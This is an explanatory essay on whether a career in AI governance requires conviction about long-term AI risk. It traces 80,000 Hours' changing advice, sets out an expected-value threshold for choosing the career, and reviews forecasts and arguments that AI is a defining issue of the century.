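# Whether a career in AI governance requires conviction about long-term AI risk

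## Where the advice came from

AI governance is the set of norms, policies, laws and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence, and the work of designing and running them. It is a young occupation with a small literature of careers advice. 80,000 Hours, an influential careers charity, told its readers to take up long-term AI policy only if they were convinced that long-term AI safety matters. Others think that political skill, experience and a general wish to serve the public are more important than any view about AI's long-term prospects.

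### What people in AI governance do

Some of them write law. In the US Congress, a lawmaker's personal staff handle whatever issues the office faces, while committee staff specialise and do more of the drafting, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government*. A day's work might produce a briefing for a member or a few lines of a bill. AI is rarely the whole job, since congressional staffers usually have very broad policy portfolios, as 80,000 Hours noted in 2023.

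Regulators turn law into rules that people can apply. Within the US Department of Commerce, the National Institute of Standards and Technology produces standards and benchmarks for judging AI systems, and the Bureau of Industry and Security runs the export controls on advanced chips. 80,000 Hours' *Technical governance* uses those controls to show how much a rule's effect can depend on its wording. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of chips above a certain performance threshold. Within months Nvidia was selling Chinese customers a new chip with the same underlying design and one specification changed just enough to fall below the threshold. Another gap let companies use controlled chips remotely through the cloud, and the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to close it.

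Outside government, think tanks produce reports and proposals, sometimes years before anyone asks for them. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University started studying export controls on AI hardware in 2019, when most policymakers were not thinking about AI. Its researchers later testified to Congress about them, and its founding director went on to advise the president on technology and national security, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research*. Evaluators test AI models for dangerous capabilities before release and report their findings. The team that is now the nonprofit METR did this with OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2023, when it was part of the Alignment Research Center. Policy staff inside the AI companies analyze threats, draft internal safeguards and deal with governments. Advocates press lawmakers for measures such as enforceable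 safety protocols for the developers of the most advanced models.

Most people start in more junior posts. *The US AI policy landscape*, another guide from 80,000 Hours, notes that people in junior posts can produce work such as policy memos and contributions to publications. It advises newcomers to get a first job in the field, build relationships and learn how policy works before they move to a job with more direct influence.

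### The sentence and its page

80,000 Hours, a charity named for the rough number of hours in a working life, is part of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. Many of them are drawn to longtermism, the moral view that effects on the far future are a key priority, and in its strong forms the main one, when choosing what to do. Longtermists give special weight to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The charity also looks for problems that few other people are working on, which is why its pages on AI policy repeatedly count the people working in the field.

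Benjamin Todd wrote in *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation* (2021) that readers "should only enter this path" if they were "convinced of the importance of long-term AI safety". He was sharing a career review from the 80,000 Hours website on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. The condition comes near the end of a passage on judging one's own fit, after the practical requirements. Government posts call for a well-rounded set of skills, an ability to meet many people and keep up with them, and patience with slow bureaucracies. Research posts typically call for the ability to get into a top-ten graduate school and a deep interest in the issues. A warning follows that the path involves controversial decisions under huge uncertainty, so a person without judgement and caution could easily do harm by accident. The passage gives no reason for requiring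 conviction, although the warning explains the need for judgement.

"This path" meant policy for transformative AI, that is, AI powerful enough to change society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Todd lists three challenges: sharing the benefits of such systems broadly, keeping them from worsening military competition, and getting the groups that build them to cooperate on safety. Only the last is about safety in the ordinary sense, so "long-term AI safety" in the famous sentence seems to be shorthand for all three, including the distribution of wealth and the risk of war.

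Todd set aside nearer-term policy, such as the regulation of self-driving cars, because a significant amount of work had already gone into it. By contrast, he estimated that perhaps 20 to 50 researchers worked full-time on technical AI safety, and said that only "a handful" of people were researching strategy or working in AI policy with a long-term perspective. Until shortly before, a would-be researcher had needed to become one of roughly the top 30 people in the field fairly quickly to get in, but he thought political and government posts could absorb hundreds of people.

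### A narrow reading and a wide one

Read narrowly, the condition is almost true by definition. If the path means working on the problems of transformative AI because other people neglect them, someone who doubts that those problems matter has no obvious reason to choose it. Advice to go into malaria research only if you think malaria is worth curing would be similarly sound and uncontroversial. The condition still adds a little, because "convinced" is stronger than "interested", and people do take jobs for the salary or the intellectual challenge.

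Read broadly, the condition applies to anyone who goes into AI governance, which makes it a substantial claim and quite possibly a false one. The page gives some support for this reading. Among the jobs to work towards, Todd lists posts at the National Security Council, the Office of the Secretary of Defense and the White House science office, as well as staff jobs in Congress. These employers do ordinary government work. His first steps include any general entry-level position in government or policy, including a think-tank internship or a place on a campaign. A student who took the sentence literally might conclude that she had to settle her views on transformative AI before applying for the internship. Yet Todd also says that most of these first steps are useful for other careers, and that the risks of starting and later switching are "not too high", which is hard to reconcile with a strict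 entry requirement.

Even the narrow reading of the 2021 sentence has come to cover a large part of the field's jobs in 2026, because some of the issues once classed as long-term have already arrived. *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, which Brundage wrote for 80,000 Hours in 2017, defined short-term policy as work on problems society already had, such as liability for driverless cars, algorithmic bias and automated surveillance. Long-term policy dealt with problems that would arise, or become much worse, once AI was far more advanced. Brundage called the distinction "not very solid", since the long-term issues might arrive sooner than many people expected, and to a fair extent they have. Auditors and regulators now test models for dangerous capabilities and control access to computing power as part of their jobs.

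### From 2017 to 2026

Miles Brundage was a researcher at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute when he wrote his guide. *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists* (Wiblin, 2017), an interview published on 6 June 2017, described the guide as newly launched. Brundage estimated that less than 10% of work on AI policy dealt with highly capable future systems, and his nearly complete list of places doing long-term research had eight entries. In the interview he said that the field had principles but nothing yet "super actionable", and agreed that some of the thinking was circulating only in internal documents. Newcomers therefore had to learn many of the field's questions from people already working on them.

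The body of Brundage's guide does not require conviction about long-term risk, though it does include a test of interest. He gave a reading list and wrote that if all of it bores you, "that's probably a bad sign", whereas finding the topic important, or spotting gaps you could fill, is a great sign. He thought work on present-day problems was less likely to have a large effect, but was a necessary or useful step for many people. He also pointed out that someone who works on an existing problem can be more certain that it is real and that the work is helping.

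80,000 Hours followed in 2019 with a guide to careers in US AI policy, drawing on conversations with senior officials, federal employees and congressional staffers, among others. The guide gave belief a milder role, saying that good outcomes seemed more likely if government had more thoughtful people who understood AI development and were "concerned about its effects on society over the long-term". This is a hope about government as a whole, and someone who shares it can still welcome many colleagues who don't have that concern. The guide said there was room for hundreds of people to build expertise, but admitted that any one of them might have little social impact.

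The sentence with the condition was in place by the end of 2021. Todd's post is dated 9 November 2021 but mentions that the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, was hiring "as of December 2021", so 80,000 Hours was evidently still revising the page around then. The sentence may be as much as three years older. The post calls CSET "a new think tank", which suggests that parts of it date from 2019 or soon after, and the charity had been recommending a list of top career paths since at least 80,000 Hours' *These are the world's highest impact career paths according to our research* (2018).

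The requirement's disappearance is easier to date. After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 had made AI a public issue, 80,000 Hours published a new review, *AI governance and policy* (Fenwick, 2023). The condensed version posted to the Effective Altruism Forum covers a much wider field: government, research, industry, advocacy, auditing and international work. Its section on fit has no condition about belief, though it says that people in policy often benefit from being comfortable around colleagues with "very different motivations and worldviews". The requirement seems to have been dropped between the end of 2021 and the 2023 rewrite. The charity updated the review again in August 2024, according to its *Topic archive*.

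By 2026, 80,000 Hours had separate pages for different kinds of jobs, and none of the three on government, policy research and technical governance lists conviction about long-term AI risk as a requirement. The considerations on the US government page, as of October 2026, include citizenship, political and relationship-building skills, and tolerance for not knowing whether one's work has done any good. The main prerequisite on the technical governance page is a quantitative background.

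The record leaves open whether 80,000 Hours gave up the condition or came to take it for granted. It does not say on any of these pages that the old advice was wrong. The condition may have disappeared because a new author rewrote the text and covered far more jobs, for many of which it would have looked odd. Meanwhile, the charity's own commitment to the subject has grown. In explaining its decision to focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all of what people can do, 80,000 Hours called helping the transition to AGI go well "a really big deal", while granting that not everyone shared its views. Its 2026 advice on government work warns readers that most of their colleagues will not be prioritising AI safety, and that they may find it hard to keep their own work pointed at "that goal", which assumes they already have the goal. Cold Takes' *Jobs that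 can help with the most important century*, a guide from outside the charity, makes the same assumption more openly. It begins by supposing that the reader is convinced, and asks what such a person should do. Advice written only for convinced readers does not need to tell them to be convinced, and 80,000 Hours may have dropped the condition for that reason.

### The two positions

Defenders of the requirement think people should be convinced that advanced AI matters greatly for the long run before they make a career of governing it. They argue that the problems that most need people are the ones no employer's daily business forces anyone to face, and that an official without this conviction will work on whatever her office assigns. Defenders might apply the requirement only to people who set strategy, or to anyone who wants to be useful in the field.

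Those who would drop the requirement hold that the work mainly needs people who can draft a definition that holds up in dealings with a chip manufacturer, get a bill through a committee, or win a busy politician's trust. They think a general wish to serve the public is motive enough, and an opinion about transformative AI can come later or never. In their view, a staffer who gets a sound reporting law passed has improved matters whatever she thinks about human extinction, and the field would have lost that law if it had turned her away at the start.

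## What conviction can mean, and how much of it is enough

Defenders and critics of the requirement can easily talk past each other, because "convinced" covers several states of mind. A reader of Todd's sentence might take it to mean any of these:

- longtermism, the moral view about the far future;
- a high probability that AI will cause a catastrophe;
- the belief that AI will transform society, whether for good or ill;
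- a belief about timing, for instance that this will happen within a few decades;
- a personal commitment to do something about it.

### Five things people run together

Longtermism is a view about what matters, and it has weaker and stronger forms. In a reply to Scott Alexander's *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill said that he preferred to promote the weaker form because he was more confident of it and the strong form recommends the same actions most of the time. Neither form includes a forecast about AI. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen told 80,000 Hours that if the present is an unexceptional moment in history, it may be best for a longtermist to invest their resources and wait for a more decisive one. A longtermist who thinks the present is unexceptional has no particular reason to work on AI now. Others accept the moral view but doubt the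 projects. *Why I'm skeptical about unproven causes* accepts that the far future is by far the most important thing to consider, but is wary of speculative work such as existential risk reduction.

In *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"*, Neel Nanda wrote that he worked full-time on AI safety and expected that work to account for the vast majority of his lifetime impact. He put the chance of AI causing human extinction at probably 10 to 20%, with high uncertainty. But he did not really identify as a longtermist, and he gave people in the distant future significantly less weight than people alive today. He thought these disagreements with his colleagues had basically no important implications for his work.

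Someone can also expect AI to transform the world and expect this to go well. MacAskill worries about people who hear how important AI is, judge the risk small compared with what AI could do for people alive today, and try to speed it up. But anyone who thinks AI is likely to end civilisation must think transformative AI is at least that likely, because such a catastrophe would itself be a transformation.

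How likely someone thinks an AI disaster is and when they expect it are also separate questions. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 10% existential risk from AI over the next century, which he reached by multiplying a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 by a 20% chance of disaster if it arrives. A person could accept both numbers and still expect any disaster to come after they retire.

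As for commitment, Nanda grants that someone can reasonably accept the arguments and still be unable to feel moved by them. He found it easier to draw motivation from intellectual satisfaction and the company of people who treat AI safety as high-status work. Many civil servants also commit themselves for decades to a subject they fell into by accident.

### Whether the moral view is needed

Alexander complained that discussions of AI in effective altruism too often began by asking people to care about their descendants in the year 30,000 as much as about themselves. He thought this was a poor way to raise the alarm about a much closer danger. He cited a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that put the chance of transformative AI at 10% by 2031 and 50% by 2052. In what he called deliberately inflammatory terms, he said unaligned AI might kill anyone now under about 50, along with everyone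 they know.

Those dates put a "long-term" risk within an ordinary working life. A graduate who was 22 when Alexander wrote would be 31 in 2031 and 52 in 2052, with a decade or more of work still ahead. On such forecasts, the risk is "long-term" mainly because its consequences would last. 80,000 Hours was revising its career advice for this reason by 2026, and told readers in a notice on its page *Our top tips for becoming a better applicant* that the hours left in their careers "matter more than ever". Short forecasts also leave newcomers less time to become useful, so someone who expects transformative AI in five years has little reason to begin with a law degree, however convinced she is of the risk.

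Alexander accepted that longtermism can change the answer. He imagined a choice between saving 1 billion people from poverty for certain and a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all 10 billion people on Earth. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives, and someone who counts only the living should be indifferent. A longtermist should strongly prefer the chance to prevent the war, because the war would also keep all future generations from existing. Alexander thought real choices rarely look like this. He estimated that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse is worth about 7,000 lives, which the best global health charities could save for $30 million. He expected that spending $30 million on existential risk would probably do much better than one in a million. Much of his case depends on that expectation, but nobody can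 measure how much such spending reduces the risk. If he is wrong, people who care only about the living should fund the health charities, and longtermism does make a practical difference.

Shulman and Thornley make a more careful version of the case, for governments. They define a global catastrophe as any event that kills at least 5 billion people. Combining Ord's figures for AI (10%), engineered pandemics (3%) and nuclear war (5%), they get a risk of at least 17% over a century, or about 1.85% a decade. For an average American, that means roughly a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. They conclude that governments should do much more even if future generations do not matter. They call the AI estimate, which supplies over half of the total, the most speculative of the three. A career choice also has to pass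 a harder test, because a person who wants to do as much good as possible must compare a job with the best other use of her time, while a government need only find that a precaution is worth more than it costs.

Zabel (2023), in *EA and Longtermism*, applied a similar argument to recruitment. Claire Zabel led a team at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, that paid for efforts to bring longtermists into the field. She wrote that neither effective altruism nor longtermism was any longer a "crux" for working on existential risk, meaning a belief on which the decision depends. A decade earlier, she argued, the risks seemed more remote, and it took unusual moral views to put them first. Since then, AI had visibly advanced, more credible people had argued for concern, and respected institutions had handled COVID-19 worse than many expected. She guessed that if her colleagues forgot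 how they had reached their views, they would recruit help by persuading people that the risks were large and near, rather than through moral philosophy. She feared that the philosophical approach was losing able people who agreed with it but then chose to do something they found more compelling.

Zabel offered this as a hypothesis, based partly on her own work, and also gave the main evidence against it. She knew of relatively few people working full-time on AI or biological risk who had been drawn in by the existential-risk message alone, although she thought this was changing. A surprisingly large share of those doing valuable work had come through effective altruism. Open Philanthropy still moved toward her view. Barnes (2023), in *Tom Barnes's Quick takes*, noted that it had replaced "longtermism" with "GCR" (global catastrophic risk) in the team's name. He was mildly against the wider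 shift, which he thought might bring in resources but weaken the community's standards of reasoning and harm longtermist projects unrelated to catastrophe.

Zabel and Alexander both drop the moral belief and rely more on the predictions. Alexander wanted listeners to argue about whether there really is a high chance that everyone will die soon, and Zabel's alternative message begins from existential risks being "plausible and soon". On their account, a recruit must still be convinced of a claim about the world, which evidence could overturn. Their arguments therefore don't support the critic who would hire people with no view about AI at all.

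MacAskill saw a danger in that and preferred to promote goals over means, because people who share a goal will change their methods when circumstances change. If AI progress slowed, he argued, longtermists would move to the next most useful thing, while those who had joined out of fear for their own lives would "just do whatever instead". Jelle Donders, replying to Zabel, made the similar point that an effective altruist will probably take existential risk seriously for as long as it deserves to be a top priority, but concern about existential risk does not make someone an effective altruist. Zabel partly agreed. She could imagine the wellbeing of digital minds coming to seem more important than the risk of AI systems pursuing the wrong goals, and recruits who cared only about survival would then be less help, but she did not think this outweighed the gain. The moral view seems to matter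 less for what people do in their first job than for what they would do if the facts changed.

### Required for what?

"Requires", like "convinced", can mean several things. An employer may require conviction to hire someone, as a charity with a strong mission might and a Senate office almost certainly would not. Conviction might be necessary for doing the work well, if people without it overlook problems or give up on them too easily. That would depend on the task and on whether belief adds anything to understanding, since an analyst can follow an argument closely without accepting its conclusion. A person might also need some degree of belief for the job to do more good than her other options, by her own estimates and values. Finally, she might need conviction to stay in the job. Nick Laing, another of Zabel's commenters, doubted that alarm about extinction could sustain people for long.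 He expected many to agree with the message but very few to devote their lives to it unless they had a richer philosophy behind them.

A person can meet one of these requirements without meeting the others. She can get the job and do it well while believing, correctly by her own values, that she should have become a doctor, and someone else can be right to choose the work but burn out in a year. Todd did not say which requirement he meant, but his review presents the path as possibly "the best way for you to have a social impact" and introduces the tests of fit as conditions for being "impactful". So he probably meant that the career makes sense as a way of doing good only for someone who is convinced. That is a claim about expected value, and it can be checked with simple arithmetic.

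### How much belief is enough

Let g be the value of a person's career in AI governance if AI proves transformative, n its value if AI does not, and a the value of the best other career open to her. Suppose g is greater than a, and a greater than n, so that she would choose governance if she knew that transformative AI was coming and something else if she knew it was not. If she gives transformative AI a probability p, a career in governance has an expected value of pg + (1 − p)n. It is at least as good as the alternative when

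p ≥ (a − n) / (g − n).

The top of the fraction is what she loses if she chooses governance and AI turns out to be ordinary. The bottom is how much more her governance work is worth if AI turns out to be transformative.

If, to use invented numbers, a = 10, n = 4 and g = 64, the threshold is 6/60, or 10%. If the governance job would be nearly as useful as the alternative even in a world of ordinary AI, so that n = 9, the threshold drops to 1/55, about 1.8%. Doubling g to 128 while leaving n at 4 lowers it only to 4.8%, so in this example picking a job that is worth doing anyway helps more than doubling the stakes. Todd remarks that most first steps on the path are useful for other careers, which in effect means that n is high early on and a beginner needs less belief. Someone considering a highly specialised post that would be pointless without transformative AI needs a firmer belief.

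Doctors reason in the same way about treatment. *The threshold model revisited* describes the classic version by Pauker and Kassirer, who looked for the probability of disease at which a doctor should be indifferent between treating a patient and not. That probability depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, clinicians may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it kills quickly, but want to be close to certain before they start chemotherapy. Being unconvinced that a patient has malaria doesn't make a doctor unfit to prescribe the treatment. Nanda's claim that a 1% chance of extinction is enough to act on rests on the same reasoning as the malaria case, and it assumes very high stakes. With a = 10 and n = 4, a threshold of 1% would require g to be about 600.

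The formula treats a as fixed, but transformative AI might make many other careers worth less, which would lower the threshold. Also, p has to be the probability of the situation in which governance work has value g. If the work has that value whenever AI transforms society, p is the chance of transformation. If it has that value only by preventing a catastrophe, p is the chance of a catastrophe, which may be far smaller.

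### Four people

A national security official might expect AI to settle the military balance within ten years and fear that China will get there first, but never think about the far future and find talk of extinction fanciful. She has the commitment and the beliefs about transformation and timing, and Todd's list of problems includes preventing AI from worsening military competition. Her p is high enough to clear the threshold easily. But her conviction may lead her to favour a race, and Shulman and Thornley warn that competing nations may cut corners on safety. Work she considers good could therefore be harmful by Todd's standards.

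A labour lawyer represents warehouse workers whose shifts and dismissals an algorithm decides. She has no opinion about transformative AI. For her, governing the AI that already exists is the most useful work available, so n is at least as large as a and no threshold applies. She belongs in AI governance as most people now use the term, though not on the narrow path Todd described.

Suppose an agnostic policy analyst gives catastrophe a 5% chance. Shulman and Thornley report that this was also the median answer in a 2022 survey that asked machine learning researchers about human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment. If his work would do good only by averting a catastrophe, then on the invented numbers a governance career with n = 4 is worth 7 to him, less than the 10 he could achieve elsewhere, while one with n = 9 is worth 11.75. He should turn down the first job and take the second,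 though his beliefs are the same in both cases. If he also thinks AI has an even chance of transforming society peacefully, and his work would help to spread the benefits, then 5% is the wrong probability to use and he has a much stronger reason to enter the field.

The last is a man who accepts every item on the list but has no political sense. 80,000 Hours warns that Washington is heavy on networking, status and influence, and suggests that people who find this draining consider research or technical governance. In a political job his g might be only 12. With n = 4 and a = 10, he would then need a p of 75%, and if g were below 10, even certainty would not be enough. If he did the accidental harm that Todd warned of, g could be negative.

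### Small chances and whole lives

As g grows, the threshold shrinks towards zero. If g is a million, as it might be for someone who counts all future generations, then with a = 10 and n = 4 the formula favours AI governance for anyone who puts the chance of transformative AI at six in a million. Many people think it is a mistake to let a tiny chance of an enormous benefit determine how someone spends their life. Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, has some sympathy with them. In *Debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good as deaths prevented*, he says he is sold on working on AI because he thinks the risk is very large and very neglected, and would be less sold if the risk were very small. Riedener, in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, objects to making g so large. He argues that caring as much about people in the far future as about our contemporaries would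 make our lives less authentic and less meaningful, although he thinks it plausible that we should do much more for the far future than we do now.

One reply is that the chances are not tiny. Nanda points out that people rightly insist that bridges and planes be far safer than 99.9%, without needing a theory of expected value. This is a good answer for society as a whole but a weaker one for an individual, because the chance that one person's career prevents a catastrophe is far smaller than the chance of the catastrophe itself, and most people in the field will never know whether they achieved anything.

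In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) observe, from anecdote, that many people who say they want to do the most good prefer fighting poverty to reducing existential risk, even where reducing existential risk has the greater expected value, and that these people explain their preference as aversion to risk. That explanation works only if the risk they dislike is that of making no difference *themselves*. The paper illustrates how odd it can be to care about one's own difference with the example of Jon, who can help after a landslide. If the landslide is severe, he will save six people and fourteen will die; if it is mild, he will save two and one will die. If Jon wants above all to make a big difference, he should hope for the severe landslide, even though the mild one would be better for the world.

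Greaves and colleagues argue that being averse to risk about the difference you make yourself is also self-defeating when many people share that aversion. Suppose each of 10,000 people can either save one life for certain or take a separate 1% chance of saving 200. Each gambler has a 99% chance of saving no one, so each person may prefer the certain option, and together they save 10,000 lives. If they all gambled, about 100 would succeed and they would save around 20,000. The example is an imperfect match for AI governance, because everyone in the field faces the same uncertainty about whether AI will prove transformative, and adding more people does not average it out. The example is a better match for uncertainty about whose memo, audit or bill will matter.

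Greaves and colleagues do not call the wish to make a difference wrong, and they leave open whether a desire for a meaningful life might justify it. Someone who wants to see results from her work can therefore reasonably turn down work that is unlikely to succeed, as long as she does not tell herself she is doing so for the world's sake. She will usually not face so stark a choice. If g includes only the interests of people now alive and the job is useful whatever happens with AI, the threshold may be a few per cent, which is well above the tiny odds that worry the objectors and well below what most people would call conviction.

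## The claim that AI is a defining issue of the century

Whether someone clears the threshold for a career in AI governance depends on a probability, and people who put that probability high usually rely on an argument with four premises:

1. AI able to do most human intellectual work is possible, and is likely to arrive this century.
2. It would change society at least as much as the industrial revolution did.
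3. How the change goes is not fixed in advance, and some early choices would be hard to reverse.
4. Few capable people work on it, so one more makes a difference.

The first three premises are about AI, and together they support the claim that it is a defining issue of the century. The fourth is about the people who already work on it. Modest doubts about each premise add up. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all four only about a 41% chance of being true together.

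### Karnofsky's version and Dafoe's

Karnofsky (2021), in *The "most important century" blog post series*, argued that this century could be the most important ever for humanity, because AI could dramatically speed up science and technology. He admits that this thesis has a "wacky, sci-fi feel". His main contribution is an explanation of how AI could cause the speedup. For most of economic history, he writes on Cold Takes, more resources led to more people, who had more ideas, which produced more resources. This feedback loop broke a couple of hundred years ago, when population growth levelled off and extra resources began to make people richer instead of increasing their number. AI that could automate research would restore the loop, because extra resources would buy more AI systems, which would have more ideas. He calls such AI PASTA, for Process for Automating Scientific and Technological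 Advancement.

A little mathematics shows why this loop differs from ordinary growth. An economy that grows by a fixed percentage each year takes the same time over every doubling. In the loop, the growth rate itself rises with the size of the economy. If Y is output and c a constant, the simplest version is

dY/dt = cY²,

and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 20 years, the next ones take 10, 5 and 2.5, and all of them together take no more than 40. On paper, output then becomes infinite. No real economy could do that, and Karnofsky himself says that even today's growth rate could not last another 10,000 years, because the galaxy has too few atoms. But the equation does show how growth of a few per cent a year could give way to something far faster once research no longer depends on the number of people.

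A year earlier, Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who then led the Centre for the Governance of AI, had made a broader case in *AI Governance* (2020). He expected AI governance to become one of the most important global issues. He wrote mainly for longtermists, but thought people concerned with present-day policy could also see the value of the field.

Dafoe observed that many longtermists picture one or several AI agents whose abilities vastly exceed ours, which he calls the superintelligence perspective. Other writers expect an "ecology" of many systems, some like agents and some more like services or corporations, that together surpass people at strategically important tasks. Most economists and policy analysts see AI as a general-purpose technology, comparable to steam power or electricity. Dafoe thinks even this mundane kind of AI could increase inequality, make repression easier, shift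 military power and undermine nuclear stability. For instance, better analysis of satellite images and undersea sensor data might leave a country's nuclear forces more exposed to a first strike.

Dafoe's argument therefore doesn't depend on the first premise. A reader who considers superintelligence a fantasy can still conclude that AI will be a defining issue of this century, as the combustion engine was of the last. But the argument's breadth leaves it vague about what to do. Dafoe concedes that choosing priorities is easier for someone who gives most areas no weight than for someone who thinks many of them might matter.

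### When AI might do most intellectual work

Forecasts of timing can differ by decades depending on the exact event in question. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, industry leaders and "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting events. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked them how likely it was that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The definition of AGI was demanding. The system had to be commercially available, outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost at most five times as much as the human labour.

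The median expert put the chance of AGI at 80%. Assuming AGI arrives, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also put the chance of AGI at 80%, with a median date of 2047. People often quote such dates without saying that they assume AGI arrives. Multiplying the experts' figures by 80% gives a rough unconditional chance of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. A graduate who is 22 in 2026 will be 35, 46 and 61 in those years, so on these forecasts she has a better-than-even chance of seeing AGI before she retires, though perhaps only near the end of her career.

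AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports a survey of people who had published at leading AI venues. The results came out in September 2026, but the researchers answered in December 2024, according to Portfolio's Hungarian-language article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). They gave a 50% chance that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, would exist by 2042. The corresponding date was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2047 in the 2023 one. But when asked when every *occupation* could be automated, they gave a 50% chance by 2098, 56 years later. A machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people ought to be able to do every job, so the two answers are hard to reconcile. The people who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so large.

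That gap is a good reason not to take any single date very seriously. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists framing effects and well-documented biases among the weaknesses of expert surveys. This survey also has limits of its own. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and got a response rate of about 10%, and people at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less at the venues it used. In the 2023 round, which Grace and her colleagues reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the forecasts also assumed that science would continue "undisrupted", which excludes a major war and presumably a long pause in research.

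Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has a more basic objection. He has argued for years that large language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, because learning to predict text does not teach a system to understand the physical world well enough or to plan in it. Many researchers seem at least partly to agree. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that when the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in early October 2026, 52.4% thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough and only 19.4% were sure that current methods were enough. But just 3.9% said AGI was impossible, and 22.3% thought it already existed, on a looser definition than the Forecasting Research Institute's. LeCun objects to a method, and the first premise allows more than seventy years to find a better one. His argument is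 therefore a stronger reason to doubt forecasts of AGI by 2030 than to doubt that it will come this century.

Recent results also make it harder to argue that current methods are nearing their limits. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that the best systems can now complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours or days, while the best systems in 2023 could complete only tasks that take seconds. The paper also notes that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced people can solve in hours or days. Much of AI research consists of writing code, which a computer can run and test immediately, so progress there may not predict progress in work such as negotiating a treaty or judging a witness.

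The Forecasting Research Institute's panel may even have been too cautious. It also forecast the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that an AI model would complete 80% of the time. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. One early result does not discredit a forecast for 2050, but it is not evidence that hype led the experts to overestimate AI progress.

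### As large as the industrial revolution

The same panel also rated AI on Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which ranks technologies by their effect on society. Electricity is a level 8, a "technology of the century", agriculture is a level 9, and the rise of humans is a level 10. On average, the experts gave AI a 35% chance of reaching level 8 by 2040, 24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10. That makes a 70% chance that AI will matter at least as much as electricity. The industrial revolution involved many technologies, so electricity alone may be too low a bar for the second premise. If the bar is agriculture instead, the panel's estimate falls to 35%, though it doesn't cover the last sixty years of the century.

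*AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known statement of the opposing view. They compare AI with electricity and the internet. They think that after a capable model is invented, companies still have to turn it into products, and hospitals, courts and factories have to reorganise their work around those products, which they do slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. A Carnegie Endowment paper on AI and labour classes them among "the patient", who expect AI to displace and complement workers gradually, over several decades or longer.

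This is a strong objection to Karnofsky's version of the premise, since his feedback loop depends on speed, but it hardly affects Dafoe's. Electricity transformed the century in which it spread, even though it took decades, and steam power was slower. Someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor can still think that AI will be one of the main things governments have to deal with for the rest of her life. She will probably expect them to rely on employment law, product liability and ordinary regulation much more than on emergency measures aimed at a few laboratories.

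Whether AI could speed up its own development is a separate question, because an AI company can automate its own research without waiting for hospitals and courts to adapt. Experts were divided about this in 2025, when METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey of eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters. Some thought automating AI research would transform the economy, while others doubted the effects would be so dramatic.

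Much of the automation has happened since then. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, AI completed 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August 2026 with only broad human supervision, up from 1% in March. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that by November, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged, and OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labour. Anthropic has announced that it may soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI".

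These figures come from companies with an interest in seeming far ahead, and they mostly measure how much work AI does. They are weaker evidence of how much faster the research advances. If human judgement about which experiments to run is the bottleneck, ten times as much code may bring only a little more progress. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman makes a similar point in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). He accepts that some systems can propose and test changes to themselves, including changes that make them better at further changes, but denies that such results demonstrate "a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence". He is right that nobody has demonstrated it. The second premise does not depend on it, as Dafoe's version shows, but a reader persuaded mainly by Karnofsky's growth loop should be less confident than the companies' figures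 might make her.

### What remains open, and what could become permanent

Dafoe describes several ways in which early developments could determine later ones. AI could make surveillance and control so effective that a totalitarian government could no longer be overthrown. In what he calls value erosion, intense competition could also push companies and countries to give up whatever slows them down, including safety, privacy and relative equality, until the survivors are those that kept the fewest such values. Karnofsky goes further in *The Most Important Century*, writing that this century's transition could produce highly stable civilisations that populate the galaxy for billions of years. He thinks it very unclear whether that would be good or bad, and cares about it because it "could go a lot of different ways".

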